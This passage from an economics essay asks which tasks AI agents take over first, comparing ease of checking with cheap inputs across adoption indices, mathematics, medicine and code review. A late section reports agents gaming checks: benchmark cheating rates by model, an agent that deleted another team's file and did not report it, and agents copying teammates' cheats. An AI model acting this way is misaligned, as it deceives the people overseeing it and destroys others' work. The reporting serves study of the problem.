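Two other language models produced nearly the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.96 between occupation scores. The result therefore doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model, but models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

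### Scoring what people have delegated

Lee and colleagues built the Agentic Adoption Index from instruction files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They started with 3.8 million files that about 196,000 accounts had made public by July 2026. They removed duplicates and files that they couldn't retrieve, had no instructions or only a very short description, were in other languages, or were unrelated to work, which left about 888,000.

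A language model then turned each file's description and each task in the government database into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between a task and a file is close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A task's score is its average similarity to all the files, and an occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores.

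This average has a consequence that is easy to miss. If $v_t$ is the list of numbers for a task and $v_s$ the list for a file, both scaled to length one, then

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} v_t \cdot v_s = v_t \cdot \bar v$$

where $|S|$ is the number of files and $\bar v$ is the average of all their lists. A task therefore scores high if it resembles the average file, whether or not anyone has built an agent for it. Suppose dental practices published 1,000 files that matched the task of writing to insurers perfectly, and the task's similarity to every other file was 0.05. Its score would rise only from 0.050 to 0.051.

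Computer programmers rank first among the 748 occupations in the index, at 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons rank last, at 0.041, and roofers, dentists and bartenders are also near the bottom. Industrial production managers rank seventh, ahead of web developers. They may rank this high because their tasks use words like "coordinate", "review" and "plan", which also appear in many instruction files, rather than because many working agents do those tasks.

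### How well do the two rankings agree?

Lee and colleagues compared their index with three other measures. The first was an earlier version of the RL Feasibility Index, which an older Gemini model had scored. The second was a 2024 measure of general exposure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, based on whether a language model with suitable software could at least halve the time a task takes. The third was actual use of Claude.

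| Compared with the Agentic Adoption Index | Rank correlation | Shared variation in ranks |
|---|---|---|
| RL feasibility | 0.562 | 32% |
| General exposure | 0.469 | 22% |
| Observed Claude use | 0.256 | 7% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. RL feasibility explains the most variation, as we would expect from the two hypotheses, but it leaves about two thirds unexplained. Its lead also narrows once we account for pay and education: RL feasibility then explains about 58 percent of the variation in the adoption scores themselves, and general exposure about 55 percent.

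The weak agreement with Claude use is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that people chat with AI about almost anything because it takes so little effort, but write instructions only for work that AI can do reliably. This is plausible, but the Agentic Adoption Index may also partly measure how tasks are worded, which would weaken its link with anything people do. The many occupations with almost no recorded Claude use can't explain the low correlation, because even if half of all occupations tied at zero, it could still reach about 0.94.

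The occupations at the top of the two indices overlap less than the correlation suggests. Only statistical assistants appear in both the RL index's top ten and the adoption index's top 20. The rest of the RL index's top ten includes travel agents, tax preparers and several kinds of clerk, while programmers, engineers and managers rank high on the adoption index. A forecaster using the RL index alone would have predicted that data entry would be the first occupation to delegate.

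### An older forecast does no better than chance

In *The future of employment* (2017), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely each occupation was to be computerised. Lee and colleagues compared the occupations Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk with those in the top half of their own index. They found that 33% of the occupations in at least one group were in both. They conclude that agents are spreading in occupations that differ sharply from those Frey and Osborne identified.

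A value of 0.33 is what two unrelated lists would produce. Take 100 occupations, with 50 in each group. If the lists have nothing to do with each other, half of the 50 high-risk occupations, or 25, will also be in the adoption index's top half. The number in at least one group is 50 + 50 − 25 = 75, and

$$\frac{25}{75} = 0.33$$

Identical lists would give 1 and opposite lists 0. If the high-risk group contains a share $h$ of all occupations instead of half, the chance figure becomes $h/(1+h)$, which is 0.29 for 40 percent and 0.38 for 60 percent. The old forecast is therefore almost no help in predicting the new index. The result doesn't mean that agents are concentrated in the jobs Frey and Osborne thought were safe.

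The lack of a relationship may come from combining manual jobs with desk jobs. Frey and Osborne put both tire builders and technical writers at high risk of automation, but tire builders are near the bottom of the adoption index and technical writers are near the top. Their forecast covered machines in general, while instruction files on GitHub are mostly for agents that work with text and software. The forecast might have done better or worse among desk jobs alone, but Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison.

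### Desk work and manual work

The same division between desk and manual work casts doubt on the correlation of 0.562. If half of all occupations were manual and half were desk jobs, two indices that both ranked every desk job above every manual one would have a rank correlation of about 0.75, even if their rankings within each half were unrelated. Two indices can therefore be more strongly correlated than these are even when their rankings of desk jobs have nothing in common.

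Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink show how much this matters by comparing their index with general exposure, first for all tasks and then for only the 10,011 tasks that don't need a physical body. The several versions of Eloundou and colleagues' measure differ in how they count tasks that need extra software built around the language model.

| Version of general exposure | Correlation, all tasks | Correlation, digital tasks only |
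|---|---|---|
| Tasks needing extra software don't count | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| They count half | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| They count half, with people as raters | 0.854 | −0.102 |
| They count fully | 0.888 | 0.005 |

RL feasibility and general exposure have a correlation of 0.912 across all tasks, but only 0.379 across digital tasks. The digital-task correlation falls to almost zero with the exposure measure Lee and colleagues used, which fully counts tasks that need extra software. Part of that last drop is a ceiling effect, because 294 of the 847 occupations with digital tasks have the maximum exposure score. But the human ratings show a similar drop.

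If two measures barely agree about digital tasks but both correlate with the adoption index, much of each correlation probably reflects the difference between desk and manual work. No one has published the correlation between the adoption index and RL feasibility for digital tasks alone, so we don't know how much of the 0.562 correlation would remain.

Lee and colleagues found that adoption scores rise with pay in occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but fall with pay in those that need a master's or more. They suggest that highly trained people may be unable or unwilling to spell out their work in advance. Manual work might also explain part of this result, because the bottom of the list includes several highly paid occupations that require both long training and manual work, such as oral surgery, podiatry and dentistry. Lee and colleagues did allow for general exposure, which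 captures some of the effect of manual work.

The most informative occupations are those where RL feasibility and general exposure differ. In digital work, these include physicists, editors and writers, because AI can save them a lot of time but their output is hard to verify or simulate. If easy checking drives adoption, they should use agents less than you would expect from their general exposure. The usage logs don't clearly show this. Reports and marketing material seem to have moved to agents earlier than sales or finance work, and scientists already delegate a lot of data analysis.

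Air traffic controllers, power plant operators and railroad conductors have the opposite profile. They write little, but instruments show them immediately how a system has responded, so their work scores as easy for AI to learn on the RL index. The usage data show no sign that agents have begun to take over these jobs. That may have more to do with how catastrophic a failure could be than with whether AI could learn the work.

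### How could someone isolate ease of checking?

Both indices begin with scores for individual tasks, so much of the necessary data already exists. A researcher could drop the physical tasks and estimate

$$A_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta V_{ij} + \gamma X_{ij} + \delta L_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is how far people have delegated task $i$ in occupation $j$, $V_{ij}$ is how easy its result is to check, $X_{ij}$ is how cheap its inputs are, $L_{ij}$ is the loss from an error, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what remains unexplained. The term $\mu_j$ controls for everything that tasks in the same occupation share, including pay, education and familiarity with computers. The easy-verification hypothesis predicts that $\beta$ is above zero, so a bookkeeper, for example, should delegate easily checked tasks first.

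This would be difficult because most of the eight dimensions rise and fall together, and a single underlying factor accounts for 69 percent of their variation. Verification and simulability have a correlation of 0.82, so each can predict about two thirds of the variation in the other, and it would be hard to tell from a regression whether agents need good checks or a simulated environment to practise in. But tool access has a correlation of only 0.03 with verification, so the data contain many tasks that are easy to check but hard for software to reach, and many that are the reverse. Researchers could use these tasks to separate the effect of checking from the effect of at least one input, tool access.

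A language model may also rate programming as easy to verify because it has read about the success of coding agents. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, shows a way to reduce this risk. Gan used a model to score 19,265 tasks on whether people mainly produce something or mainly judge it, and separately rated AI's ability to do each task. Four people then scored a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing the model's ratings. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the four people's average, although the four disagreed considerably with each other.

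Gan's results also show why comparisons within occupations matter. In every period since 2012, employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations that mostly produce things than in those that mostly judge them. There was no break after 2022, so the recent difference is weak evidence of an effect of AI. About four fifths of the difference also disappeared when Gan compared occupations within the same broad family. A link between easy checking and adoption could be just as old, or depend just as much on which families of jobs are compared.

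An experiment would avoid most of these problems. A company could add automatic checks to a random half of its tasks, then see whether staff hand more of those tasks to agents than of the rest. The tasks, workers and software would otherwise be the same on average in both halves.

### Did programmers go first because they build the tools?

Programmers build AI agents, so they had the first chance to use them. They knew what the agents could do, tried them on their own work and could change whatever didn't fit. In the adoption condition, this reduces the set-up effort, whether or not software is easy to check. On this account, software has a large share of agent activity because programmers made the tools.

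The data behind the adoption index can't rule this out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their files probably over-represent technically skilled early adopters. They found similar results with about 53,000 files from the Manus Skills Marketplace, so GitHub alone doesn't explain the results. But people who publish agent instructions on a marketplace are probably enthusiasts too.

Codex adoption within OpenAI supports the toolmaker explanation. The company's legal and recruiting staff adopted Codex only months after its engineers, and contracts didn't become much easier to check in that time. But these staff had training and worked alongside the engineers who had built the product. If difficulty of checking had been the main obstacle, the legal staff should have remained far behind.

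Payroll clerks' work is easy to check, but they don't build AI tools. They rank third on RL feasibility, yet finance makes up only a small part of agent activity. This also favours the toolmaker explanation, although ordinary software has done most payroll calculation for decades and may have left little for agents to take over.

But the toolmaker explanation doesn't explain why programmers delegated some parts of their own work and kept others. In Claude Code, people made most of the decisions about what to build and left most of the decisions about how to build it to the agent, even though they had the same tools for both. This difference fits the easy-verification hypothesis, because tests can show whether code runs but not whether it was worth writing. A simpler explanation is that users have to tell an agent what they want before it can do anything.

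If programmers led only because they build the tools, their lead should shrink as companies release convenient agents for other professions, as much in hard-to-check work as in easy-to-check work. If ease of checking matters, accountants should catch up with programmers sooner than strategy consultants do. The rapid growth of Codex use among lawyers is some evidence for the first explanation so far, but it started from a very low base.

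### What do other studies of task traits find?

Studies of chatbots provide little support for either hypothesis. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) uses data on four million Claude conversations that Anthropic had matched to tasks in the government database. A language model scored about 3,500 of these tasks on 35 traits, and the paper compares the scores with each task's share of conversations.

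| Trait of the task | Rank correlation with Claude use |
|---|---|
| Needs new ideas | 0.173 |
| Involves a lot of information | 0.157 |
| Needs original output | 0.151 |
| Is done the same way again and again | −0.131 |
| Has predictable outcomes | −0.135 |

The list of traits doesn't include ease of checking. The closest trait is predictable outcomes, since a person who knows what to expect can quickly spot a wrong result. People used Claude slightly less for tasks with predictable outcomes, but this is at most weak evidence against the easy-verification hypothesis because the correlations are tiny. Even the need for new ideas accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in ranks.

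These conversations aren't delegation, either. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten ideas reads them all and uses the best, so a bad idea does little harm. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that companies may prefer to automate repetitive tasks through the API, where a chat log wouldn't record them. A trait like repetitiveness could therefore make a task less common in chat logs but more likely to be delegated.

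*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. The interviews took place in 2024, before agents were common. Twelve percent of the workers used generative AI in their jobs, and those in occupations more exposed to AI were much more likely to use it. The link was stronger for workers who had degrees, did abstract thinking in their jobs or had a say in decisions at work. It was no stronger for workers with routine tasks or in larger workplaces.

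In 2024, larger workplaces were no better than smaller ones at turning exposure to AI into use. This matters for the cheap-input hypothesis because large employers should have done better if AI had a high set-up cost, which they can spread over more work. The result makes sense for chatbots, which need hardly any set-up. Agents need access to files and accounts, so they may follow a different pattern.

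Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, take agents into account. They split the government's tasks into 99,157 smaller ones and had three language models rate what AI could do at four stages, from the years before chatbots to the arrival of agents in 2026. Workers generally reported using AI most in the occupations whose exposure rose most. Like the other exposure measures, this shows that people tend to use AI where it is capable, which both hypotheses predict.

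Their method of splitting tasks would be valuable in a study of checking, because a single verification score for a whole task hides differences between its parts. Preparing a tax return, for instance, includes collecting documents, calculating taxable income, talking to the client and authorising the return. A program can check the calculation, but it can't easily detect whether the client has forgotten to mention a second job.

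### Research tasks at OpenAI

Comparing tasks within one technical workplace removes the differences between desk and manual work, and most of the differences between toolmakers and everyone else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much coding agents are speeding up the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents successfully monitored training runs without human help 79 percent of the time, but succeeded only 25 percent of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

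This fits poorly with a simple version of the easy-verification hypothesis. Engineers can test whether serving code gives the right output and how fast it runs, but an agent watching a training run may miss a subtle problem that nobody notices until much later. If ease of checking decided what agents do well, we might have expected the reverse order.

Task length could explain some of the difference. In October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. The completion rate was therefore about 11 points lower for tasks twice as long, while the gap between monitoring and serving code is 54 points. Length could explain the whole gap only if one kind of task took many times longer than the other.

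Serving code may also be harder to check than it looks, because some faults appear only when thousands of people use a system at once, and testing for them requires expensive hardware. OpenAI's figures measure success, while the hypothesis concerns adoption. A researcher might still give an agent a job it fails three times in four, as long as a quick test shows which attempts worked. The success rates show that "software" is far too broad a category for a forecast, but we can't use them to test the hypothesis without ratings of how easy each task is to check.

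The company's spending bears on the cheap-input hypothesis. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. As in the Cornish copper mines, the heaviest users are people whose results are worth so much to their employer that the bill hardly matters, not people whose work uses little computing.

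### Mathematics and machine-checked proof

Mathematics offers a test within a single field, because some results are much quicker to check than others. For example, the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n$ holds from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. Anyone can verify this counterexample in a minute, whereas a proof that a claim is always true may run to hundreds of pages and take experts months to read.

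If AI does best where checking is easiest, counterexamples should make up a larger share of its results than of human results on similar problems. AI's share is hard to interpret without that comparison, because a counterexample exists only if the claim is false. If most open claims are true, even a system that was very good at finding counterexamples would produce few of them.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, or 21 percent. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems, so the model produced a result for roughly one in eleven. Its success wasn't confined to counterexamples, which are the quickest results to check, but without a matching figure for mathematicians we can't tell whether it was unusually good at them.

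Machine-checked proof complicates this test. Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs in a language called Lean so that a small program checks every step, which makes a long proof almost as easy to verify as a counterexample. Once AI systems write their proofs in Lean, the easy-verification hypothesis no longer predicts that they will do better at counterexamples, so a modest share of counterexamples isn't evidence against it.

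Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 percent of OpenAI's results. The other 58 percent, about 216 results, would better test whether easy checking matters. If it does, counterexamples should be more common among them than among comparable human results, but nobody has published that breakdown. Even the breakdown could miss the effect, because a system trained on machine-checked proofs might also have learned to write good proofs in ordinary language.

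Lean also matters when AI produces results faster than people can read them. In a simple illustration from Gan's model, a program can check a fifth of all output and people have time to check half of the rest, so together they check 60 percent. If output doubles and the number of people checking stays the same, the share falls to 40 percent. If a program can check everything, the share stays at 100 percent however much output grows. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October results and repaired 14 others, so the results still needed checking.

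Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind. No one had yet done this for OpenAI's results when Leech and colleagues wrote, a few days after the release. This check usually takes much less time than reading the proof, because the definitions may fill one page and the argument a hundred.

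The overall speed of AI's progress in mathematics fits the easy-verification hypothesis better than the mix of results does. Few fields have such reliable checks or have changed so fast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These include the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved on 20 November. But mathematics has other advantages. It needs no laboratory, its literature is already digital, and a wrong proof rarely hurts anyone. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results took between $100 and $1,000 of computing, which is very little compared with the years mathematicians had spent on some of the problems.

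## Why are some easily checked jobs still done by people, and some hard-to-check ones already automated?

People still run power plants and direct air traffic mainly because one mistake could be catastrophic and the law makes a person responsible. AI already produces large amounts of music and marketing text, even though their quality is hard to judge, because a bad result does little harm. The harm an error can do, the law, and links between neighbouring tasks can all change the order in which work moves to AI. Slow human review and slow organisations mostly affect how fast work moves, although they can change the order if they delay one field much more than another.

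The adoption condition shows when an obstacle changes the order. Each task moves to an agent once the running cost falls below the task's break-even level, $b$. An obstacle that adds a cost $o$ lowers that level to $b - o$. If task 1 has the higher break-even level, it still moves first unless

$$o_1 - o_2 > b_1 - b_2$$

In the earlier office example, the break-even running cost was 85 dollars for software fixes and 50 dollars for marketing drafts. Adding 30 dollars of paperwork to each would delay both without changing their order. A 40-dollar security review that applied only to software would lower the break-even cost of software fixes to 45 dollars, so marketing drafts would be automated first.

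### Work in which one error is a disaster

Air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators score high on the RL Feasibility Index. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point to immediate feedback from instruments, verifiable outcomes, a limited set of possible actions and short chains of decisions. These features are very useful in a simulator, where a mistake does no harm. In a live control room, instruments may show a mistake only when it is too late to undo.

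It is also much harder to check that an agent is reliable than to check one of its decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers' time costs 10 dollars per flight and that destroying an airliner costs 1 billion dollars. Even a free agent would then save money only if it caused at most one more accident per 100 million flights than the controllers do. To be 95 percent confident that an accident rate is below $p$, an airline regulator would need to see about

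$$n = \frac{3}{p}$$

flights without an accident. For one in 100 million, that is 300 million flights, or more than seven years of the world's airline traffic at roughly 40 million flights a year. For a software fix that may fail 2 percent of the time, 150 successful fixes are enough. Simulated flights are cheap, but they help only if the simulation includes the rare combinations of events that cause real accidents.

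A staffed control room may still contain a lot of automation. A nuclear reactor shuts itself down when certain readings leave their safe range, and the operators handle situations that fixed rules don't cover well. Ordinary control systems took over much of the easily checked work long ago, so the work left to people may be harder to check than the job's overall score suggests.

The law is a separate obstacle to automation. US federal rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running. Under such a rule, an AI agent can't replace the operator, however cheap or accurate it is. Governments tend to write the strictest rules for the most dangerous work, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the rules and how much from the danger. Either way, control rooms will probably be automated later than their learnability scores imply.

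### Who may make a diagnosis?

Medicine shows how far an AI system's ability can exceed its authority. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported a study in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

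The diagnoses were easy to mark because the cases had known answers, but in a clinic the right answer may take months to emerge. A generalist would also normally refer a very hard case to a specialist, so the comparison probably exaggerates what patients would gain. Even with a perfect score, the system couldn't practise medicine, because American states license people to do that. A hospital that uses AI to suggest a diagnosis generally still needs a doctor to take responsibility for it.

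This requirement means that using AI still takes a doctor's time, and it may also make the final diagnoses less accurate than the system's own. If the physicians in Microsoft's test had overruled every diagnosis that differed from their own, their combined accuracy with the system would have been 36 percent, the same as without it. Real doctors would probably do better than that, because recognising a good diagnosis is often easier than thinking of one.

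The law already allows machines to decide some narrow questions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, who can catch a false alarm. AI may therefore take over this kind of screening well before general diagnosis, even if its advantage over doctors is greater in general diagnosis.

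Unlike licensing, liability puts a price on mistakes without forbidding delegation. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that economist Christian Catalini expects a shift from selling software to selling "liability as a service". A supplier that knows how often its agent fails could agree to pay for the damage. That would reduce the customer's losses from errors, so the customer might delegate work that it has no good way to check.

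Legal rules can change the order of adoption and make it vary from place to place, and they don't always reflect how dangerous a use of AI is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars as examples of people protecting existing arrangements, and say that the cars are safer than human drivers. A forecaster who considered only the consequences of errors would miss obstacles like these.

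### Work in which a bad result hardly matters

Deezer, a music streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. No automatic test can show that a song is good, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink place musicians among the occupations with high general exposure to AI but low RL feasibility. A forecaster who relied on ease of checking would have expected AI music to come late.

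Uploaders don't need a reliable check because a bad song costs them almost nothing. If generating a song costs 10 cents and one in 50 attracts some listeners, each success costs 5 dollars on average. The other 49 don't harm the uploader, and listeners can skip them.

But upload counts greatly overstate how far AI has replaced musicians. AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, partly because the company leaves them out of its recommendations. Up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Someone who collects royalties by using software to play a track thousands of times doesn't need anyone to like it. Some of these tracks are therefore uploaded because checks on who is listening are weak, not because listeners tolerate mediocre songs.

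Books show a similar pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites research by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled new book releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. AI can spread quickly in a field even when its output is worse than people's earlier work, if those who publish it lose little when it fails.

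Businesses can also test routine marketing text on customers. A shop can send two versions of an email to a few hundred customers each, see which gets more clicks, and send that one to everyone else. The test can't show that the email is well written, and a misleading subject line might win, but the shop learns enough to choose between the versions. This may help explain why marketing material seems to have moved to agents before finance work, although the evidence for that order is weak.

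Music doesn't count as easy to check just because people can decide in a minute whether they like a song. They can decide just as quickly whether they like a business strategy. If a quick opinion counts as a check, nearly all work is easy to check, and the easy-verification hypothesis no longer predicts which work is automated first. It is better to define checking strictly and estimate the harm from errors separately. That harm clearly changes the order, since hard-to-check work can be automated earlier if errors do little damage, and easily checked work can be delayed if they do a lot.

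### Tasks that move together

Both hypotheses rank tasks individually, but the value of automating a task can depend on what happens to the tasks around it. Economists often explain this with the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 even though most other parts worked. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe's steps.

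*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to AI. (This is Avi Goldfarb, not the Goldfarb who studied electrification.) In its model, the quality of the product is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the product. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better.

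In a simple version with invented figures, a worker has one day for three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. A perfect product is worth $1,000. A machine does a task at a quality of 0.9 and costs $200 a day.

| Machines | Quality of the product | Value | Value minus machine cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037 | $37 | $37 |
| One | 0.9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.225 | $225 | $25 |
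| Two | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 | $810 | $410 |
| Three | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | $729 | $129 |

If the price of a machine fell gradually from 500 dollars, the firm would buy none until the price reached about 386 dollars and would then buy two at once, because buying only one wouldn't be worthwhile. It would never use a third machine, even a free one, because a worker who can spend the whole day on one task does it better than a machine. The firm therefore automates two of the tasks together and leaves the third to the worker, although the machine is equally good at all three. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another like this, exposure indices, which average the scores of separate tasks, will overstate how much work people lose.

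Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar conclusion by a route that involves checking directly. They treat a job as a sequence of steps. When AI performs several neighbouring steps in a row, which they call a chain, a person checks only the result of the last one. The expected time that person spends is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

where $t$ is the time needed to request and check the final output once, and each $q$ is the chance that AI gets that step right. The division appears because the person has to start again whenever any step fails.

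One of their examples is a data scientist who finds data, analyses them and writes a report. Suppose these steps take a person 30, 120 and 120 minutes (all figures here are invented). Requesting and checking AI's work on them takes 40, 40 and 30 minutes per attempt, and AI succeeds 90, 80 and 90 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Expected minutes of the person's time |
|---|---|
| The person does everything | 270 |
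| AI does all three steps, and the person checks each | 128 |
| The person finds the data; AI does the rest, and the person checks both steps | 113 |
| The person finds the data; AI does the rest as a chain | 72 |
| AI does all three steps as a chain | 46 |

If the data scientist checks every step, it makes sense to keep finding the data personally, because that takes 30 minutes and delegating it would take 44. Once AI analyses the data and writes the report in one go, having it find the data too adds less than five minutes. The search then moves to AI because the steps next to it did, even though it is no easier to check.

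This result depends on the person spotting every failure at the end. A report based on the wrong data can look convincing, and a data scientist who didn't see the data may not notice. Some of the time saved by chaining may then come from letting errors through. The model also assumes that failures at different steps are independent, but one misunderstanding of the request could spoil every step.

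The model also predicts that AI will do less where the steps suited to it are scattered. A lecturer can delegate background research, slides and examples as one block and check the finished lecture. A tutor needs similar material, but only a little at a time, between questions to the student, so delegating it saves less.

To test these predictions, Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined ratings of AI exposure with records of how people used Claude, and had a language model put each occupation's steps in order. Steps done by AI tended to be next to one another. Occupations whose exposed steps were scattered used AI for fewer of them, even when the total share of exposed steps was the same. Most tellingly, when similar steps appeared in different occupations, people were more likely to use AI for the step in the occupation where AI also did the neighbouring steps. But the language model may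 have put the steps in the wrong order, and occupations that use AI for neighbouring steps may simply have people who are keener to use it.

Automatic switches, which connected telephone calls without an operator, were at first profitable for American telephone companies only in larger markets, partly because connecting calls affected so much of the rest of the business. Links between tasks change the order in which companies automate them, and a ranking that treats each task separately leaves those links out. A forecaster needs to know which steps come next to each other and whether a mistake in one shows up in the final result.

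### When people can't review fast enough

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it, even in software, where checking is relatively easy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI in June 2025. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

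The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company closed the gap mainly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more code in total than before, but the share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent. Because the total number of changes also grew greatly, roughly nine times as many received no human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that this measure would miss many defects and any code that has become harder to maintain.

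Other companies' projects show the same tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes written without detectable use of AI. For changes by "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the share reviewed fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. AI-written changes in general typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than other changes, but this gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between contributors.

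Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether the extra code reached users by comparing more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using every generation of tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, and the number of software releases by only 30 percent.

Comparing the 180 percent rise in commits with the 30 percent rise in releases slightly exaggerates how much is lost between the two. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software. With the earlier tools alone, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases.

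Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. This means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two matter equally and human effort stays fixed at 1, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the amount of work arriving from the earlier stage. Raising $X$ by 40 percent raises output by 14 percent, and raising it by 180 percent raises output by 24 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, but some such limit exists whenever the elasticity is below 1.

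Demand may be another limit, since faster review wouldn't help much if nobody wants the extra apps. In four large app stores, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more new apps but no increase in the total use of apps during their first three months.

Within software, slow review mainly delays the gains from delegation. Across fields, it can change which ones adopt AI autonomy first, because some employers can skip human review more safely than others. The company that He and colleagues studied could let AI approve a change and reverse it later if something broke. A hospital can't reverse an operation that way, so a shortage of reviewers would hold back surgery more than software.

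### Checks that agents can cheat

An automatic check helps a buyer only if passing it means the work is good. Agents sometimes find a way to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often this happens. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repetitions of each variant.

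Cheating rates varied by model, from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8 percent for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The agent would have passed a check that measured only free space.

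Cheating can also lead a buyer to choose the worse agent. Suppose one agent properly completes 60 of 100 tasks and cheats to pass the check on one more, so it passes 61. Another properly completes 40 and cheats on 50, so it passes 90. A buyer who sees only the pass rates will choose the second agent, although more than half of its accepted results are fake.

Instructions can encourage agents to cheat. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject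 one.

Buyers can respond by keeping some tests hidden or having a second AI review the work. But according to Murray, Catalini and colleagues warn that two AI systems with the same assumptions may repeat each other's errors. This risk applies to companies that rely on AI reviewers, including the one where automated review reached 84 percent of pull requests.

Among tasks that look easy to check, how easily a model can cheat affects which ones people delegate first. A complete mathematical proof in Lean is hard to fake. A few software tests are easier to get around, and a single target such as free disk space is easier still. We should therefore expect people to delegate work with complete checks before work with partial ones. This effect will shrink if other developers' models come to cheat as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra.

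### Do organisations set the pace?

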